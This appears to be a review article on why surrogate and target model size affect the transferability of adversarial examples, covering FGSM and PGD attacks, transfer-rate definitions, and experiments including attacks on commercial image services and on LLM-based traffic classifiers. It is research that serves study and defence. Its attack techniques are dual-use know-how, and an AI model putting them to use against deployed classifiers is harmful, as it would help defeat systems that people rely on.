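# Why surrogate and target capacity affect adversarial transferability

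## Transfer attacks and the meaning of model capacity

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the model is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a label. A person usually sees no difference between the original image and the altered one, but the network labels them differently, often with high confidence. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, even when the second has a different design and learned from different training images. This is called adversarial transferability. It lets attackers target a system they cannot inspect by creating the altered image on their own model and then submitting it to the system. The success rate varies greatly between pairs of models, partly because of the size and complexity of both models.

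### How a gradient attack builds an adversarial image

A classifier learns by lowering its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient has one entry for each pixel value. The entry's sign shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss, and its size shows how steeply the loss would rise.

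The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change an image, so that the image still looks like the original. In most image experiments, each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε. The common setting is 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a digital image, according to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Stricter tests use 8/255 or 4/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack as a search, within the set S of permitted perturbations, for the one that makes the loss largest.

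The quickest way to search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation of at most ε per pixel value would raise it more.

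Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes are enough. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, of average magnitude m, and adds up the results. The sign perturbation changes each input by ε and shifts the sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same size, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative contributions to the sum mostly cancel. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

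Real networks bend, so the gradient at x is a good guide only close to x. The stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the nearest value within ε. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It counts as descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

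An attack's success rate on the model that supplied its gradients is a poor guide to its success rate on other models. Wang and colleagues ran one-step and ten-step versions of an attack on 1,000 images, using gradients from ResNet-50. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, and the ten-step attack fooled it on 99.6%. On a different network, VGG-16, the one-step attack did better, succeeding on 54.6% of the images compared with 36.5% for the ten-step attack.

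### Surrogate and target

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an image using the gradients or outputs of one model, the surrogate, then tries it on another, the target, without access to the target's gradients. In Wang and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 was the surrogate and VGG-16 was a target. In a white-box attack, the attacker builds the image directly on the model it is meant to fool, so the two figures for ResNet-50 itself are white-box results.

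An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, and it works by lowering the loss for that label. "Targeted" here refers to the label, not to the target model. Targeted attacks transfer far less readily than untargeted ones. In the experiments of *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), images that produced the chosen label on their own surrogate rarely produced it on another model. Even when the chosen label only had to be among the other model's top five predictions, the match rate was at most 10%. With a budget of 4/255, most of the attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) had a targeted success rate near zero. Targeted and untargeted success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

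Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), 47.6% of one-step adversarial images built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13, but only 19.1% of those built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap alone. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) accordingly treats every ordered pair as a separate case, which gives 3,540 transfer tests from 60 detectors.

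### Three things that "capacity" can mean

Papers on transfer use "capacity" and "complexity" loosely and often conflate size, capacity and effective complexity. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) equate capacity with the number of parameters, while Wu and colleagues use that number as a rough proxy for capacity. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) use complexity to mean a learning algorithm's ability to fit its training data, which one can reduce by removing parameters or keeping their values small.

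Size is a network's number of parameters, depth or width, which are known from its design before training starts. Capacity is the range of functions the network could fit under some setting of its weights. Effective complexity is how irregular the network's learned function is.

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses the expression ax² + bx + c to show the difference between capacity and effective complexity. The expression can represent any quadratic curve, and that is its capacity. When a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, it becomes x + 1, a straight line, so its effective complexity is lower even though it still has three parameters. Hu and colleagues define capacity as the upper limit of effective complexity over all settings of the weights. Adding layers cannot lower that limit, because a deeper network can use its extra layers to pass the signal through unchanged.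 But trained networks often end up far below the limit.

The same separation appears in real networks. Demontis and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. Both had two hidden layers of 50 units and about 42,000 parameters, so they were identical in size and capacity. One was trained without regularization and the other with weight decay of 0.01, a penalty on the squares of the weights that keeps them small. The network with weight decay had smaller input gradients and was more robust to white-box attack. It was also the better surrogate, because adversarial images built on it fooled other models more often.

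Weight decay works here by limiting how sharply the network can respond to changes in its input. This is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) explains that, for networks with common activation functions, this constant cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. Smaller weights reduce these factors and therefore the bound. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) works through this argument for a single-layer network.

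But lowering the limit on how irregular a function can be does not guarantee that the learned function becomes more regular. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022), networks with weight decay had larger Lipschitz constants than networks with a direct penalty on the constant. The constant is also an imperfect measure of irregularity, since a steep straight line has a large one but is perfectly regular. The eights-and-nines example is solid because Demontis and colleagues measured the input gradients rather than inferring them from how the models were trained. They warn that measures of this kind allow comparison only between models that share a learning algorithm. A larger gradient in a neural network than in another kind of classifier would therefore prove little.

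Size and effective complexity can also increase together, so they are easy to confuse. In the 2024 Lipschitz experiments, a two-layer network kept a smaller Lipschitz constant than a four-layer one, and the constant rose during training. Replacing a small network with a larger one from the same family increases size, almost certainly raises capacity, and may or may not change the irregularity of the learned function. That comparison alone therefore cannot establish which of these changes affected transferability.

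### How to count a transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs built on the surrogate that also fool the target. Papers differ on which inputs go into the denominator. Wang and colleagues count every image they attacked. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the images that fooled the surrogate. If P images fooled the surrogate and Q of those also fooled the target, the rate is Q/P. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) uses the same ratio and distinguishes it from the target's error rate.

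In a hypothetical case, an attacker runs the same attack on a small surrogate and a large one, then tries the resulting images on the same target. All three models label all 1,000 original images correctly.

| | Small surrogate | Large surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fooled the surrogate | 900 | 500 |
| Fooled the surrogate and the target | 540 | 300 |
| Fooled the target only | 10 | 20 |
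| Transfer rate over all images | 55% | 32% |
| Transfer rate over images that fooled the surrogate | 60% | 60% |

The large surrogate looks much worse when all images are counted, but the two surrogates are equal when only the images that fooled their surrogate are counted. The attack was too weak for the large surrogate and failed to fool it half the time, so counting all images treats those failures as poor transfer. More steps or a better attack might close the gap without any change to either model.

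The second rule also has a weakness. The 500 images on which a weak attack succeeds are probably easy ones that almost any perturbation would make both the surrogate and the target misclassify. Equal transfer rates of 60% could therefore hide a real disadvantage. The comparison is safest when the attack fools both surrogates nearly every time, because the two rules then give almost the same result. When that isn't possible, a transfer rate means little unless the white-box rate is reported with it.

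Kurakin and colleagues calculated the transfer rate in two ways for the same experiments, and the gap between the attacks depended on which was used. Their surrogate and target were two copies of the Inception v3 network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Over all 1,000 images, the one-step attack fooled the target 52% of the time and a basic iterated attack 51%. Over only the images that the surrogate labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the rates were 56% and 46%.

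The rate for another iterated attack, which aimed for the label the surrogate rated least likely, fell from 32% to 13%. The fall is probably due to ordinary classification errors, since a network of this kind mislabels more than a fifth of unaltered images, and a count over all images treats those mistakes as successful attacks. Failed attacks on the surrogate cannot explain the fall, because this attack fooled it almost every time.

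Mistakes that a target makes without any attack matter most when comparing different targets. Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3 from half to double, and accuracy on unaltered images rose with width. A count over all images would therefore show wider targets making fewer mistakes even if the attack had the same effect on every target. Mamede and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the target labelled correctly before the attack. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that every model in the comparison labelled correctly, which also kept the set of images the same for every target. The strictest definition, in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), counts only images that both the surrogate and the target labelled correctly before the attack and on which the attack fooled the surrogate. Without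 those conditions, the rate would also depend on the accuracy of both models and on the strength of the attack.

Model size can matter in both the surrogate and the target. The first question is how enlarging the surrogate changes the perturbations its gradients produce, and why those perturbations then transfer more or less often to a fixed target. The second is how the target's response to the same altered images changes as the target grows, with the surrogate held fixed.

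## What has been observed when surrogate or target size changes

The cleanest measurements of size and transfer date from 2018, when Wu and colleagues varied the depth of small networks and kept most other things the same. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described below repeats that design. They mostly compare networks that differ in much besides size, and some report the opposite result. The evidence on size therefore still depends heavily on the 2018 measurements.

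### Surrogate depth on handwritten digits

Wu and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The networks had zero, two, four or eight hidden layers of 500 units each. The one without hidden layers is a linear model with 7,850 parameters, while the deepest has about 2.15 million. They generated the adversarial images using FGSM with a budget of 40/255. The table gives the percentage of these images that the target mislabelled.

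| Hidden layers in surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – | 29.8 |

In every column, where only the surrogate changes, the transfer rate falls as the surrogate gets deeper. Against the target with two hidden layers, for instance, it drops from 62.9% for the linear surrogate to 29.2% for the deepest one. Along each row, where only the target changes, the rate varies by at most 4.6 points. On these networks, using a deep surrogate instead of a linear one halves the transfer rate, while the target's depth has little effect.

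The drop in transfer tracks depth more closely than it tracks the number of parameters. Going from no hidden layers to two multiplies the parameters by more than 80 and lowers transfer by 13 points, while going from two to eight multiplies them by only 3.3 and lowers transfer by 20 points.

The linear network's results may be unreliable. Wu and colleagues state that all the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images and more than 98% on the test images, which is hard to believe of a linear classifier, since one normally gets about 92% of MNIST test digits right. If its accuracy was lower than stated, its ordinary mistakes would inflate the fooling rates in its column, and it is the most easily fooled target in every row where it appears. Without that column, no row varies by more than 1.7 points, so the target's depth would matter even less.

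The choice of attack is a bigger concern. FGSM takes a single step, which suits a linear network, but with eight hidden layers the gradient may stop being accurate long before the end of a step as large as 40/255. The grid does not include white-box success rates, so some of the fall from 63% to 30% may reflect a weak attack on the deep surrogates.

The same one-step attack gave less consistent results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Wu and colleagues used ResNet surrogates with 20, 44 and 56 layers and a perturbation budget of 10/255. Against a DenseNet target, the transfer rate fell with surrogate depth, from 71.6% to 65.8% and then to 40.3%. Against a ResNet-20 target, however, the 56-layer surrogate did slightly better than the 44-layer one, at 66.2% compared with 65.4%.

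The last drop in transfer rate against DenseNet, more than 25 points between ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, is suspiciously steep. The two surrogates differ by 12 layers and 0.1 points of test accuracy, and their transfer rates against another target differ by less than one point. The drop is more likely due to a peculiarity of one trained network than to a general effect of depth.

### Larger and smaller networks on ImageNet

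On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues tested two ResNets, two VGG networks and two DenseNets against one another. They used FGSM and a five-step attack, both with a perturbation limit of 15/255. Five-step images built on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, while those built on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-18 57.2% of the time.

That gap could mean that the larger network is a better surrogate, or only that ResNet-18 is easier to fool, because swapping the two networks changes both the surrogate and the target. Testing both surrogates on the same set of other target networks removes the ambiguity.

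| Target | ResNet-18, one step | ResNet-101, one step | ResNet-18, five steps | ResNet-101, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 51.8 | 38.9 | 58.0 | 41.6 |
| VGG-16 | 45.1 | 33.1 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.1 | 33.2 | 49.2 | 46.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 35.8 | 43.2 |

ResNet-18 is the better surrogate in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is DenseNet-161 under the five-step attack, where ResNet-101 leads by 7.4 points, although ResNet-18 is slightly ahead on that target with one step. Averaged over the four targets, ResNet-18's lead shrinks from 8.5 points with one step to 5.7 with five, so the smaller surrogate's advantage depends partly on the number of attack steps.

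Whether the smaller surrogate transfers better also depends on the model family. DenseNet-121 beats DenseNet-161 in five of eight comparisons on targets outside the family, often narrowly. VGG-13 beats VGG-16 in only two of eight, and no VGG gap exceeds about two points. Across the three families, the smaller surrogate wins 14 of 24 comparisons, close to the 12 expected by chance.

Results in the same table vary far more regularly with target size than with surrogate size. When the surrogate was fixed and came from outside the target's family, the larger target was harder to fool in all 24 comparisons. Five-step images built on VGG-13 fooled ResNet-18 26.8% of the time and ResNet-101 only 10.8%, while the smallest gap, between the two VGG networks, was a tenth of a percentage point. Wu and colleagues also ran a separate 100-step test with ResNet-34, ResNet-152, VGG-13 and VGG-19, and the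 larger target was again harder to fool in all six such comparisons.

The direct swap favoured ResNet-101 because ResNet-18 was the easier target. Ordinary classification errors cannot explain this, because every network labelled the original images correctly. But the larger networks are also more accurate in general, and they may have classified those images with a larger margin, so that a perturbation had to change their outputs more. On MNIST, where the networks with hidden layers were about equally accurate, target depth had almost no effect.

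In the paper's table, the five-step rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 is 15.9%. The text mistakenly gives the one-step rate, 19.1%, as the multi-step rate, so it understates the gap with the 58.7% rate in the reverse direction.

Comparisons across families raise a different problem, because two common measures of size can rank the same networks in opposite orders. VGG-13 has 13 layers with weights and about 133 million parameters, while DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and about 8 million parameters. Five-step adversarial images built on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-18 63.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those built on VGG-13. The more successful surrogate was therefore the smaller network by parameter count but the larger one by depth.

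Wu and colleagues plotted many surrogates by test error and number of parameters, with VGG-19 as the target. The best surrogates had low error and few parameters. They describe this as a result about deeper models, but the plot does not establish that, because a network can be deep and still have few parameters.

### Width and adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues changed width instead of depth, comparing a simple and a wide version of a network on CIFAR-10. They concluded that higher capacity decreases transferability. Their main evidence comes from networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarial images correctly by training on them.

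Their tables record the target's accuracy on transferred images, so a higher number means less transfer. The surrogate and target always started from different random weights. The figures below are for a seven-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and each cell gives the target's accuracy on unaltered images, then on transferred ones.

| Surrogate and target | Both with ordinary training | Both with adversarial training |
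|---|---|---|
| Simple to simple | 92.7% to 6.6% | 79.4% to 57.7% |
| Wide to simple | 92.7% to 1.4% | 79.4% to 65.2% |
| Simple to wide | 95.2% to 10.9% | 87.3% to 72.1% |
| Wide to wide | 95.2% to 0.0% | 87.3% to 64.2% |

With adversarial training, transfer between wide networks was no weaker than between simple ones when measured by the drop in accuracy. The attack lowered the wide target's accuracy by 23.1 points and the simple target's by 21.7. The claim that transfer between wide networks is weaker rests on accuracy under attack, which was 64.2% for the wide target and 57.7% for the simple one, but the wide target was also more accurate before the attack.

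When one network was simple and the other wide, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by only about 15 points, whichever network was the surrogate. Among the adversarially trained networks, then, matching widths helped the attacker more than any particular width did.

With ordinary training, the wide surrogate did more damage than the simple one to both targets, which contradicts the claim. The multi-step figures are too close to zero for much comparison, but FGSM gives the same ranking. It left the simple target at 27.6% accuracy with the wide surrogate and 32.9% with the simple one, and the wide target at 21.3% and 34.9%, respectively.

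On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues doubled the number of filters in both convolutional layers of an ordinarily trained network and saw a mild increase in accuracy on transferred images, which weakly supports their view. Together, their results do not show that wider surrogates transfer worse in general, and their results on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks suggest that extra width and extra depth may have different effects.

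### Surrogate size against commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four commercial image-recognition services, run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The size and design of these targets are secret, so the study provides evidence only about the surrogate. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, they made 36,000 adversarial images from 200 originals, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training and attack. The services return several labels with confidence scores. For objects, an attack succeeded if no sufficiently confident label matched the original class.

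Mao and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates how much each choice adds to the success rate. For object classification, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 changed the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For gender classification, the rate was about two points lower with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-18.

In the regression, surrogate depth also appeared to matter little compared with other choices. In the object task, the target service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in success rates. Adding the choice of attack to the regression raised the explained share from 65.6% to 89.9%, and then adding surrogate depth left it at 89.9%.

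Mao and colleagues argue from two further experiments that a surrogate of medium depth is best. ResNet-34 transferred better than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035) to a VGG-16 target on their own machines. Against the commercial services, a VGG-16 surrogate beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within a tenth of a point of VGG-11.

The VGG figures do not look like an optimum in depth. If about 16 layers were best, 13 or 19 should also do better than 11, and neither does. A lucky training run for VGG-16 would also make it stand out from its neighbours. The small error margins in the regression do not rule this out, since they reflect variation across attacks and services, not how much a second VGG-16 might differ from the first.

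The range of sizes is also narrow. Mao and colleagues point out that a two-layer network, the most complex surrogate that Demontis and colleagues used, reached only about 15% accuracy on their object task. A test on realistic photographs that requires accurate surrogates therefore cannot include the very simple networks for which the MNIST effect was largest.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Klause and Bunzel (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, testing 20 ready-made image classifiers with 14 attack settings. They concluded that attacks transfer best from simple surrogates and succeed most often on complex targets. Averaged over attacks, the reported success rate rose from 79.1% on ResNet-18 to 86.7% on ResNet-152. The lowest rate was 68.0%, on SqueezeNet, a very small network, and the highest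 was 87.3%, on the largest RegNet.

The target result contradicts the 2018 ImageNet comparisons, where the larger ResNet was always harder to fool. But Klause and Bunzel's success rates look wrong. They never define the rates, and they report that targeted PGD transferred 75% of the time and untargeted PGD only 46%, although untargeted attacks usually transfer more often. They also report a 93% success rate for one transferred attack, while direct attacks on the same networks averaged 87%.

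These figures would make sense if the study had recorded the target's remaining accuracy instead of the attack's success. The ranking of targets fits that reading, since the largest RegNet is very accurate on unaltered images and SqueezeNet is not. Both conclusions would then reverse. Large targets would be more resistant, as in the older ImageNet table, and AlexNet, an old and inaccurate network, would be among the worst surrogates instead of the best. This explanation is conjecture, but the figures are too odd to count as a replication or a refutation.

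A result from network security favours the larger surrogate. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) studied classifiers that use the size, direction and timing of an encrypted connection's first 30 packets to guess which application produced the connection. They trained a system to pad and delay packets so that blocked traffic would resemble traffic from an allowed application. The system learned by attacking a local surrogate, and they then tested its output on four classifiers.

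The classifier GGFAST labelled 84.2% of the altered connections as the chosen application when UniNet was the surrogate, and 72.6% when FastFlow was. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy describe UniNet as the higher-capacity model. It is also a Transformer, which compares all the packets with one another, whereas FastFlow processes them in order. UniNet was also the most accurate of the four classifiers, at 96.5%. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

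The success rates against GGFAST differ by nearly 12 points, and attack strength probably explains only a little of that gap. When attacking the exact model it had trained against, the system succeeded 92.7% to 93.9% of the time for UniNet and 89.2% to 91.4% for FastFlow, a difference of only a few points.

In a related test, the simplest surrogate did as well as the others. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) attacked language models that identify intrusions from text descriptions of network traffic. Mean success rates over eight pairings of dataset and target were 50.5% when the surrogate was logistic regression (a linear model), 49.6% when it was a small neural network, and 50.1% when it was XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees).

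Despite those averages, the surrogates differed widely on individual targets, and in both directions. XGBoost succeeded 59.4% of the time on one target, compared with 40.4% for logistic regression, but logistic regression led by 42.2% to 30.3% on another. In a control experiment, Li changed the same features at random, and one language model still failed 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for changes guided by XGBoost. Since random changes achieved about three quarters of the effect, the three surrogates' similar averages may reflect the target's fragility more than the surrogates' capacity.

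### What else changes with size

Small size alone does not make a good surrogate, and accuracy is the most obvious confounder. Wu and colleagues included LeNet, a small early convolutional network, among their surrogates on CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-20 and 94.2% for DenseNet. Adversarial images made on LeNet with a one-step attack fooled DenseNet 28.7% of the time, while those made on ResNet-20 fooled it 71.6% of the time. With five steps, the rates rose to 30.6% and 85.9%.

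LeNet was also hard to fool. It misclassified about 25% of the images built on the two accurate networks, only slightly more than the 23% of unaltered test images it gets wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that accurate networks must have similar boundaries between classes because they all approximate the true ones, while an inaccurate network has its boundaries elsewhere. This explanation fits LeNet as both surrogate and target, but not the linear MNIST network, which was probably the least accurate of its group and was still the best surrogate.

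Architecture family often matters more than size. Five-step images transferred between VGG-13 and VGG-16 about 91% of the time, but images built on either network fooled ResNet-101 and the two DenseNets no more than 17% of the time. In the intrusion data, Li found that attacks built on XGBoost fooled LightGBM, which also uses decision trees, 44% of the time on one dataset and a neural network only 4% of the time. Target design matters even when the images are identical. Wang and colleagues built images on four convolutional networks at once and tested them on four Transformer-based targets. The images fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Visformer 67.5% of the time.

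The choice of surrogate can also distort comparisons between attack methods, because an attack that seems to transfer well may just have a well-chosen surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, replacing the usual ResNet-50 surrogate was enough to produce high success rates in a standard test.

The training method can matter more than any size effect described so far. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an attack generated on a simple network with ordinary training reduced another such network to 6.6% accuracy. The same attack left an adversarially trained network of the same size at 78.1%, slightly below its 79.4% on unaltered images.

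A surrogate's robustness may be a poor predictor of how well its attacks transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to a standard set of white-box attacks and took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With about ten models, a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance, so the test rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

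*Defense That Attacks* (2025) is better designed to separate the effects of training recipe and architecture, because it trains each of 36 architectures both ordinarily and adversarially. Its transfer tests use eight surrogates and 16 targets. All the surrogates are small members of their families, such as DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, so the tests can measure how well attacks transfer from small surrogates to large targets, but not how transfer changes as the surrogate grows.

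Even two networks with the same architecture, data and training recipe can behave differently as surrogates. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, then used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 images, using the same settings for both. The two surrogates gave the same untargeted outcome 80% of the time, but in many of those cases both had failed to fool the target. When Katzir and Elovici removed the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

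The average transfer rate may be more stable than the results for individual images, because two surrogates can succeed on different images and still have the same overall rate. The attack also placed its examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference between networks can reverse the outcome, so a stronger attack might give more consistent results. Even so, the experiment shows that perturbations from two supposedly identical networks can transfer differently. A comparison of a small and a large network should therefore include several training runs of each, and the depth comparisons above give no indication that they did.

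Attack effort is the last confounder and the easiest to remove, because more steps can bring every surrogate's white-box success rate close to 100%. With one attack step, adversarial examples from ResNet-101 transferred to DenseNet-161 less well than those from ResNet-18, but with five steps they transferred better. The MNIST grid, which contains the largest surrogate effect in this literature, used a single step.

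### The regularities to be explained

1. **Firm:** Architecture family and training recipe can change transfer rates by more than size does within a family.
2. **Mixed:** Among networks that have learned the task well, the shallower one is often the better surrogate. The effect is large on MNIST and clear for ResNets on ImageNet, but small or absent for VGG networks and for ResNets tried on commercial object recognition.
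3. **Mixed:** A larger target from the same family is harder to fool. This held in all 30 ImageNet comparisons, but target depth made almost no difference on MNIST, and the one recent study that reports the opposite has unreliable figures.
4. **Mixed:** An inaccurate network is a poor surrogate even if it is small. LeNet is the clearest case, and the linear MNIST network is a probable exception.
5. **Weak:** A surrogate of middling depth transfers best. The evidence rests on a few individual networks.
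6. **Weak:** Wider networks transfer less. The apparent effect between adversarially trained networks disappears after allowing for their accuracy on unaltered images, and wide surrogates with ordinary training transferred better.

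## Gradient alignment and the size of the target's gradient

In the simplest mathematical account of transfer, Demontis and colleagues treat the target's loss as linear over the short distance a perturbation covers. The effect of a transferred attack then depends on three quantities: the perturbation budget, the steepness of the target's loss, and the angle between the two models' input gradients. The surrogate's size can matter only through the angle, while the target's size can also matter through the steepness.

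### The derivation

Let g_T be the target's input gradient at the original image x, and g_S the surrogate's. The budget ε here limits the total length of the perturbation δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a small perturbation, the target's loss is approximately

$$L_T(x+\delta) \approx L_T(x) + \delta \cdot g_T$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. An attacker who knew g_T would choose the δ that makes this product largest. Without access to the target, the attacker maximizes δ · g_S on the surrogate instead. A dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best perturbation spends the whole budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

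$$\hat{\delta} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

Inserting this perturbation into the target's loss gives the increase caused by the transferred attack:

$$\Delta L_T = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues write S for the length of the target's gradient and R for cos θ, so the increase in the target's loss is εSR. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so R is 1 and the increase is εS. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that the transferred attack achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect the increase, because the attack uses a perturbation of size ε however steep the surrogate's loss is.

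Suppose the budget is 0.1, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's gradient points along (1, 0). The target's gradient has length 5, so a white-box attack raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The surrogate's perturbation is (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This is 60% of the white-box increase, equal to the cosine of 0.6 between the two gradients.

A larger target might have a gradient of length 10 but a cosine of only 0.3 with the same surrogate. The white-box increase doubles to 1.0, while the transferred increase is still 0.1 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.3. A larger target can therefore be both more sensitive and less aligned, and a transfer test alone would not distinguish it from the smaller one.

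### From a higher loss to a wrong label

A transfer rate measures how often the target mislabels adversarial examples, so it depends on the target's margin as well as the increase in loss. In their evasion experiments, Demontis and colleagues used a classifier score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the margin is its absolute value. With their loss, the label flips once the loss has risen by that amount. If the two targets in the example had margins of 0.2 and 0.4, an increase of 0.3 in each one's loss would fool only the first.

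The gradient's length therefore means little without the margin. Multiplying a classifier's score by ten makes both its gradient and its margin ten times larger but changes no labels. This is one reason Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. Their high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

Deep networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the correct label. With two classes, the loss gradient is 1 − p times as large as the score gradient. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, its loss gradient is only 0.001 times as large as its score gradient. A larger, more confident network can therefore have a tiny loss gradient at the original image and still be easy to fool.

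The cosine is also only an approximate guide for most image attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value separately and follow the sign of the gradient. The increase in the target's loss is then ε sign(g_S) · g_T. If the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (5, −0.1), the cosine is 0.58. But with ε = 0.1, the sign perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which changes the target's loss by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, a slight decrease instead of the intended increase.

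### The digit and malware experiments

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on two tasks. The first was the eights-and-nines task, repeated ten times, each time with 5,900 images to train the targets, another 5,900 to train the surrogates and 1,000 for testing. The second was detecting malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attack could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any, so that the malware would still work.

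Five kinds of classifier served as both surrogates and targets. Three were linear: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the widest possible margin, logistic regression, and ridge regression. The other two were an RBF SVM, which can draw curved boundaries, and a neural network. Each had a high-complexity and a low-complexity version that differed only in regularization strength, so these experiments did not vary model size.

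The table shows results on the digits for a perturbation of length 1. Each cell gives the value for the high-complexity target first, then the low-complexity target. The alignment and transfer columns are averages over the ten surrogates, calculated from the paper's full grids. These surrogates were trained on as much data as the targets.

| Target | Mean alignment with surrogates | Error under white-box attack | Mean error under transferred attack |
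|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.24, 0.61 | 96%, 19% | 18%, 9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.31, 0.46 | 89%, 60% | 16%, 14% |
| Ridge regression | 0.22, 0.40 | 100%, 83% | 14%, 12% |
| RBF SVM | 0.50, 0.60 | 17%, 10% | 5%, 5% |
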